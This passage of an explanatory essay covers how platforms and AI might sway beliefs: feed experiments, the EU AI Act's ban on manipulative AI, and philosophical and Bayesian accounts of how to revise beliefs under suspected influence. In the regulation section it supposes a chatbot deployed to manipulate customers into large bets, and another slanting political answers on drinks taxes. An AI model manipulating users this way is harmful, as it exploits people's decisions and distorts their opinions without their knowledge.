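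Bagchi and colleagues also note that the researchers had registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows when a study will take place could therefore improve its feed during it. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and the election is an obvious alternative explanation. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* adds that when academics rely on a platform's own categories for content, other researchers can't properly check the results.

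A company can also stop cooperating whenever it chooses. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers had used to follow what spread on Facebook. US Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter to Meta that this was a retreat from transparency. Meta did not repeat the partnership for that year's election.

Researchers can study some questions without the platform's cooperation. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* describes a method by Piccardi and colleagues, who asked volunteers to install a browser extension that used a language model to reorder their feeds. In an experiment on X during the 2024 campaign, changing how much hostile partisan content people saw shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers knew exactly what they had changed, but the platform could still change which posts were available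 to reorder. The method also covers only volunteers using a browser, while many people read social media on their phones.

### What a regulator would have to prove

The AI Act goes beyond disclosure and bans some forms of influence outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would have to show that:

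1. someone sold or used an AI system that employs subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones
2. the aim or the effect was to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
3. this caused them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
4. the decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The Act's ban can cover techniques that aren't hidden. Its preamble includes those that people notice but can't resist, which is closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues.

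The third condition is a counterfactual effect, which nobody can observe in one person. A regulator might still prove it for a group, which the ban also covers. Suppose a betting company gives a manipulative chatbot to a random 10,000 of its customers and an ordinary one to another 10,000. If 12% of the first group and 7% of the second place a large bet, the manipulative chatbot caused at least about 500 people to bet who otherwise would not have. The regulator could show this without being able to identify those people among the 1,200 who bet, but it would need the company's records or a similar experiment of its own.

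The ban would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that slanted its answers on drinks taxes. Mentioning a true fact about poor families is not obviously deceptive, and opposing a tax is not obviously a significant harm. It would also be hard to call the slant purposeful if it came from articles in the training data. The ban seems better suited to chatbots that push people into ruinous bets or debts than to most influence on political opinion.

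### The costs of inspection

Data showing who saw what also reveal a lot about individuals. Participants in the Twitter study consented, but the researchers could not publish the full data, so other scientists can check only part of the work. To protect privacy, Meta added random noise to the dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used, which makes small effects harder to detect.

Researchers who receive filtered data may not know what is missing. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to academics left out about half of its American users. An Italian researcher noticed only because the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published.

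Companies also have legitimate secrets. The political advertising rules let them report payments as ranges, and under the Digital Services Act a platform can ask the regulator to change a data request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. But outsiders can't easily judge whether a claim of secrecy is genuine.

Detailed disclosure can also help manipulators. Jackson reports that Facebook stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old because many groups spreading false claims about the election were new. An organiser who knew the rule could create groups a month in advance. Companies could publish such rules after a delay, or show them only to approved researchers, but then the public would have to trust those researchers.

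People often overlook advertising labels. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans reported in 2016 that fewer than one in ten participants recognised a sponsored news article as advertising. The label's position and wording affected recognition, so better design would help, but many readers of chatbot advertisements also missed the labels.

People who do notice labels may trust unlabeled content more. In a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, participants who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, participants were willing to share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without one. If these rates held however many warnings there were, fact-checkers would have to label about a third of false headlines before total sharing fell below its original level. But people would probably read less into a missing warning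 if warnings were rare.

Sponsorship labels could mislead in the same way. A missing label is good evidence that nobody paid for an article only if most paid articles carry labels, and readers can't tell whether they do because nobody has counted the paid articles without them.

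## What to believe when an influence is suspected but cannot be checked

The woman who read the soft-drink article may never find out who paid for it. The page has no label, nobody at the website has answered her e-mail, and no experiment can show what she would have thought if she hadn't read it. She still has to decide how confident to be that the tax is a bad idea. Philosophers have mostly approached this problem through the example of a philosopher who had doubts about his education.

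### Oxford or Harvard

In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. There he came to accept the distinction between *analytic* statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and *synthetic* ones, which depend on what the world is like ("most bachelors rent their homes"). W. V. Quine, who taught at Harvard, had attacked this distinction. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation tended to accept it if they had studied at Oxford and reject it if they had studied at Harvard, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

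Philosophers call this an *irrelevant influence*, something that helped produce a belief but has no bearing on its truth. Such influences are common, since upbringing shapes most people's politics and religion. If they all made beliefs irrational, people would have to give up a large part of what they think. A reviewer in New Left Review finds Cohen's charge of irrationality "rather strained", because few people would call a belief irrational just because there might be an equally strong case against it that they haven't heard. But Cohen had heard the arguments that convinced the Harvard students, and they hadn't convinced him.

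Ronald Dworkin thought that someone in this position should look at his reasons and forget about his biography. If the reasons are good, he can count himself lucky to have had an upbringing that led him to them. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, tests this reply with an imaginary experiment. A participant watches a short video, reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, finds the data compelling and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters e-mail her. For half of the participants, the video contained subliminal cues that made them find the data compelling, and the experimenters can't tell her which half she was in. (Real subliminal cues are probably nowhere near this powerful.)

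The participant can't reasonably argue that she must have been in the lucky half because pet therapy works and she believes it does. The experimenter, however, can reasonably say she is lucky that nobody primed her. Someone may have secretly primed the experimenter too, but she has no particular reason to think so, whereas the participant has learned that there is a 50% chance that she was primed.

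### Reasons to doubt and reasons to trust

Vavova's principle is that people should, as far as they can, revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the evidence and arguments for it. Being mistaken includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident, as well as being wrong.

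On this principle, Cohen probably should have been less sure. He thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers, and still thought so after his years at Oxford. If there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, students at one of the universities were wrong about it. Apart from his own view of the arguments, Cohen had no reason to think they were the ones at Harvard.

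Cohen would have had a reason to suspect the Harvard students' judgment more than his own if Quine had been spellbinding, Oxford's A. J. Ayer had been a bore, and students tended to adopt the views of charismatic teachers. That reason would have had nothing to do with the analytic/synthetic distinction itself.

A stricter principle would require people to revise a belief *unless* they have good independent reason to think they are not mistaken. Vavova's principle requires the woman to become less confident when she finds a paragraph that matches a trade-association briefing, but the stricter one would already have required her to lose confidence in everything she has ever read, except where she could show independently that the writer was reliable.

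To show that, she could look the article up on a fact-checking site, but then she would need an independent reason to trust the site. A study of fact-checkers' accuracy might provide one, if she had a reason to trust the study. Eventually she would have to rely on her own memory and eyesight, which she can't check without using them. Philosophers have long imagined a brain in a vat that receives artificial experiences of an ordinary life, and the stricter principle would require her to rule that out too. Nobody can do this, so everybody, including people who had never been deceived, would have to give up nearly all their beliefs.

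Vavova's principle stops this regress because it requires nothing of people until they have a specific reason for doubt. It therefore does not help against an influence that leaves no trace. If the association had hidden its involvement completely, the woman could reason impeccably and still be wrong about the tax.

The principle also leaves open how far to revise, and even in which direction. Someone who knows only that something has distorted her opinion can easily over-correct or under-correct. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, discusses a kind of evidence that at least indicates the direction. One of his examples is a billionaire who has sincerely concluded, from sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft. Another is a socialist politician with close ties to the unions, who has concluded that the import restrictions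 the unions favour also help the world's poor.

Both beliefs might be true, but they suit their holders so well that self-interest has probably influenced how they weighed the arguments. Worsnip thinks this should usually make them less confident. The billionaire also knows which way his interests would have pushed him. Similarly, if the woman drinks two cans of cola a day, she can tell, without investigating anyone else, that opposing the tax is convenient for her.

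### Is a belief's history a separate problem?

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless case. He believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory caused the belief and is also a good reason for it. So telling people what caused their belief is a criticism only if something is wrong with the cause.

According to Vavova, White thinks the trouble in cases like Cohen's is really disagreement. Intelligent people who knew the same arguments reached the opposite conclusion, which would be worrying however Cohen had reached his own. White considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen knows that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. He grants that Cohen should still worry, but argues that the likely explanations for why the students would reject it lead back to disagreement. For example,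 they might reject it because Harvard's professors present a strong case against it.

Vavova replies that there can be reason to doubt a belief even when nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire country, a citizen who found out would have good reason to doubt what everyone around her believed. This seems right, and the soft-drink case supports it. If the article had persuaded the whole town, nobody would have disagreed with the woman, but an invoice from the association would still have given her reason to reconsider.

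White could say that the invoice is ordinary evidence of an unreliable source, and that explaining it takes no special theory of irrelevant influences. Vavova might not object much, since she treats disagreement and irrelevant influences as two kinds of evidence of error. For practical purposes, they agree that we shouldn't give up a belief merely because it has a cause. The cause matters if it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.

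### When the evidence allows more than one answer

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that many people with Cohen's worry need not be troubled by it. She defends *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion. For example, palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call most of them irrational. They may have different standards. Some may care more about a theory's simplicity, for instance, and others about how much it explains.

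Consider someone who grew up in a religious community, has thought long and hard about the arguments for God's existence, and finds them convincing. She then realises that she would have become an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield says that she could put two questions to herself, leaving aside her own reasoning about God:

- Was I likely to end up with an irrational belief?
- Was I likely to end up with a false one?

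If the evidence allows both answers, and both communities teach reasonable standards, she was going to end up with a rational belief either way, but it might well have been false. So whether she should worry depends on whether the concern is that her belief is irrational or that it is false.

Schoenfield argues that the question about falsehood can't be the right one. She imagines a perfectly rational man who works through the same arguments alone in a cave and concludes that God exists. If the evidence allows both answers, he also had no reason beforehand to expect to reach the true one. A rule based on the question about falsehood would require him to give up his belief even though nothing irrelevant had influenced it.

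Someone could accept the argument's result and say that the man in the cave shouldn't be so sure. Schoenfield also points out a tension in her own view. A permissivist should refuse a pill that would give her a different set of rational standards, yet she apparently has no reason to worry if she learns that she took one years ago.

Schoenfield is less confident that Cohen need not worry about his belief. He formed it as an adult, so it may conflict with standards he already had and so be irrational for him. Beliefs from childhood are less likely to have this problem because the rest of a person's views developed around them. Her argument is also less reassuring about drinks taxes than about God, because people can measure how sales and health change after a tax, which leaves less room for opposite conclusions that are both rational.

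When it is unclear whether to revise a belief or keep it, it may be better to investigate. Suppose the woman learns that one of the 200 news sites in her region has been selling articles to lobbyists. A 1 in 200 chance that it was the site she read should hardly change her opinion of the tax, but it is a good enough reason to find out which site it was. If nobody will tell her, she can look for better evidence about the tax, and with enough of it she can judge the tax without knowing how the article affected her.

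### A manipulator who also chose the tests

Schoenfield gives an example of crude manipulation in which a scientist flips a coin to decide whether the argument for a claim or the argument against it will seem convincing, then zaps someone's brain to produce that effect. All these views agree that anyone who learns this happened to her should lose confidence in her conclusion, because the argument would have seemed good to her whether or not it was.

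A more thorough manipulator is harder to deal with. Suppose the soft-drink association paid for the article and also, years earlier, for the school course in which the woman learned to judge scientific studies. The course taught her that only laboratory experiments count, but most of the evidence for drinks taxes comes from cities that introduced them. When she checks the article carefully by the standard she was taught, it passes.

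If she has heard nothing bad about the course, Vavova's principle doesn't require her to do anything. If she hears who paid for it, she should assess the article without relying on what the course taught her. She can probably do that, because she knew before the course that the obvious way to check whether something works is to see what happened where people tried it.

But if the association had shaped every standard she has, she would have nothing left to judge with. Vavova considers a version of Cohen whose beliefs form an upside-down pyramid, all resting on the analytic/synthetic distinction. He can't set the distinction aside to ask whether he is likely to be wrong about it without setting aside all his other beliefs too. Vavova's principle therefore doesn't require him to revise his belief in it.

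Oddly, this means that a victim of total manipulation has less reason to change her mind than a victim of clumsy manipulation. But the alternatives are no better. White holds that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their own reasoning without an outside check, but that reasoning would feel the same to someone whose standards a manipulator had chosen.

Schoenfield's argument protects only beliefs based on rational standards, and the woman can't tell from the inside whether hers are rational. A manipulator who starts early also has the most time to make other beliefs fit with the early ones, so a good fit is little reassurance. Further investigation could fail too, since she would judge whatever she found by the standards from the course. The stricter principle would require her to give up the belief and all her others, and it would require the same of everyone who had taken an honest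 course.

Hardly any real manipulator has that much control. The association can teach people to ignore studies of cities, but it can't easily keep them from encountering other evidence against their beliefs. If the woman predicts that the tax won't affect how much soda people buy, and sales in her city then fall by a third, she will have a reason for doubt that didn't come from the course.

### What a doubtful source is worth

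When the doubt is about a source, the woman can calculate how much to discount what it tells her. Suppose an honest writer would report that drinks taxes do nothing for health with probability 0.9 if that is true and 0.1 if it is false. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose there is only an 80% chance that the writer is honest, and that a dishonest one would say the same thing regardless of the truth. The combined ratio is

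(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.92 / 0.28 ≈ 3.3.

A 20% risk of dishonesty takes away almost two-thirds of the report's weight, not the one-fifth a reader might expect. Out of 100 such writers, 28 would make the claim even if it were false, and 20 of those 28 are dishonest.

| Chance that the source is honest | Likelihood ratio of its report | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
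|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 90% |
| 99% | 8.3 | 89% |
| 90% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 80% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 52% |

Better research can't overcome the doubt, because even if the honest writer were infallible, the ratio would be only 1/0.2 = 5. In general, if *h* is the chance that the source is honest, the ratio for its report can't exceed 1/(1 − *h*).

The same formula works for a person's own judgment. The participant in Vavova's experiment has a 50% chance of having read the data properly. If an unprimed reader is as reliable as the honest writer, her finding the data compelling has a ratio of 1.7, so she should be about 63% sure that pet therapy works.

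The discount applies only when a source says what a dishonest one would have said. If the article had concluded that the tax works, a writer paid by the association would not have written it, so the article would keep its full ratio of 9 in favour of the tax.

The report should also affect how much she trusts the writer. If she thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true, hearing it should lower her confidence in the writer's honesty from 80% to 67%, because dishonest writers make the claim more often than honest ones do. If she thought it had only a 10% chance, her confidence should fall to 42%. People who think a claim is absurd will therefore lose trust in those who report it, which is reasonable if they had good grounds for thinking it absurd.

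### Suspicion as a tool of manipulation

Anyone who can lower people's trust in a source can weaken its true reports without answering them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen described in 2020 how whole communities can work this way. He calls a group that doesn't hear from the other side an *epistemic bubble*, and one whose members have learned to distrust outsiders an *echo chamber*. A bubble may end when its members come across the missing information, but members of an echo chamber can read the other side's arguments every day without being persuaded.

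This protection can be strong. Suppose a member thinks there is a 10% chance that the outside press is honest, and that otherwise all of it is repeating the same lie. The ratio then can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.1. However many newspapers report that her leader is stealing from the members, and however good their evidence, they can raise her suspicion from 50% to at most about 53%.

Leaders of such groups often warn that outsiders will attack them, and they seem to be proved right when the attacks come. Outsiders would criticise a fraudulent leader, but they would also criticise an honest one if those outsiders were as corrupt as he says. If criticism is equally likely in both cases, say 95%, the fulfilled prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not make anyone trust the leader more.

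Nguyen argues that people in an echo chamber may be reasoning well from what they have learned about whom to trust, so lessons in critical thinking may not help them. He thinks people usually begin to escape by coming to trust someone outside. His example is Derek Black, who was raised by prominent white nationalists as a future leader but left the movement after a Jewish fellow student kept inviting Black to Friday dinner. One case can't establish how often this works, and Nguyen's argument doesn't show how common echo chambers are.

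Warning people about a source in advance isn't always manipulative. Telling smokers in 1960 to distrust the tobacco companies' research was good advice. That warning was about particular companies that had money at stake in the subject, and people could find evidence for it without relying on whoever gave it. A warning against everyone who disagrees is more suspicious, because frauds depend on such warnings, which honest people seldom need.

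People can also discredit evidence by claiming it is fake. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that as convincing fakes became common, people caught on camera would find it easier to deny what they had done. They called this the *liar's dividend*. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the safety of its cars might be deepfakes. The judge was not persuaded and said Musk could be questioned under oath about whether he had made them.

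A false denial can weaken evidence without convincing anyone that it is fake. If people think there is a 1% chance that someone would forge an incriminating recording of an innocent speaker, such a recording can have a likelihood ratio of up to 100. If the denial raises their estimate to 20%, the maximum falls to 5, even if the speaker has never produced a fake.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians regained some support by falsely dismissing written reports of a scandal as misinformation, but the tactic didn't work when people had seen a video. The video result is only partly reassuring, because the researchers collected their data before realistic AI video was widely available.

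### Sources, records and reversals

The woman can compare the article with other sources, but their number matters less than whether they could all be dishonest for the same reason. If two writers each have an independent 80% chance of being honest, two matching reports have a combined ratio of about 11 (3.3 × 3.3). If the same company owns both sites, so that they are either both honest or both dishonest, the ratio is only 4.1. With ten such sites in agreement, it falls to 2.4, below the 3.3 for a single site. Unanimity is therefore a reason for suspicion here, as it was with the leaflet's five favourable studies.

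She should therefore look for sources with different owners and motives, and check whether they did their own research or copied the same press release. A health charity that campaigns for the tax is not neutral, but the soft-drink industry is unlikely to have paid for its report. If both sides accept a figure, it is probably sound.

A written record of her past opinions would help with a different problem, which is that people misremember what they used to think. In 1972 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. If the woman had written down before reading the article that her support for the tax was 55 out of 100, along with her reasons,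 she would at least know that it had since fallen to 45.

The record wouldn't show that the article was responsible, but she could list what she had learned in the meantime. If the only new item was the figure about food budgets, which the website has since withdrawn, she would have a good reason to go back to 55. Recording what she read and where is probably more useful than recording why she changed her mind, since her explanation could be a confabulation. The record also has to be safe from tampering, as the choice blindness experiments showed.

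She can also change how the evidence is presented. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they said one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they said 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. The large replication project that found no effect of glimpsing a flag reproduced this result, but with a smaller effect. If the woman's opinion of the tax depends on whether she reads that it takes money from poor families or that it prevents illness in them, she knows that the wording is partly responsible for her opinion, but not which version misled her.

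Another test is to imagine the opposite result. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston reported in 1984 that people judged studies of the death penalty less one-sidedly when told to ask themselves whether they would have given a study the same rating if it had found the opposite. Telling people to be fair and unbiased didn't help. The woman could ask whether she would have accepted the article's three studies so readily if they had found that drinks taxes work.

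Reversing the order is harder to do alone, because she can't read the article for the first time again. She could give the same material to two friends who have no opinion on the tax, with the article first for one and last for the other. If they reach opposite conclusions, the order may have mattered, though they could also disagree for other reasons. If they agree with each other and with her, the order probably doesn't explain her opinion. But if all the material came from the association's side, they could agree with her for that reason alone.
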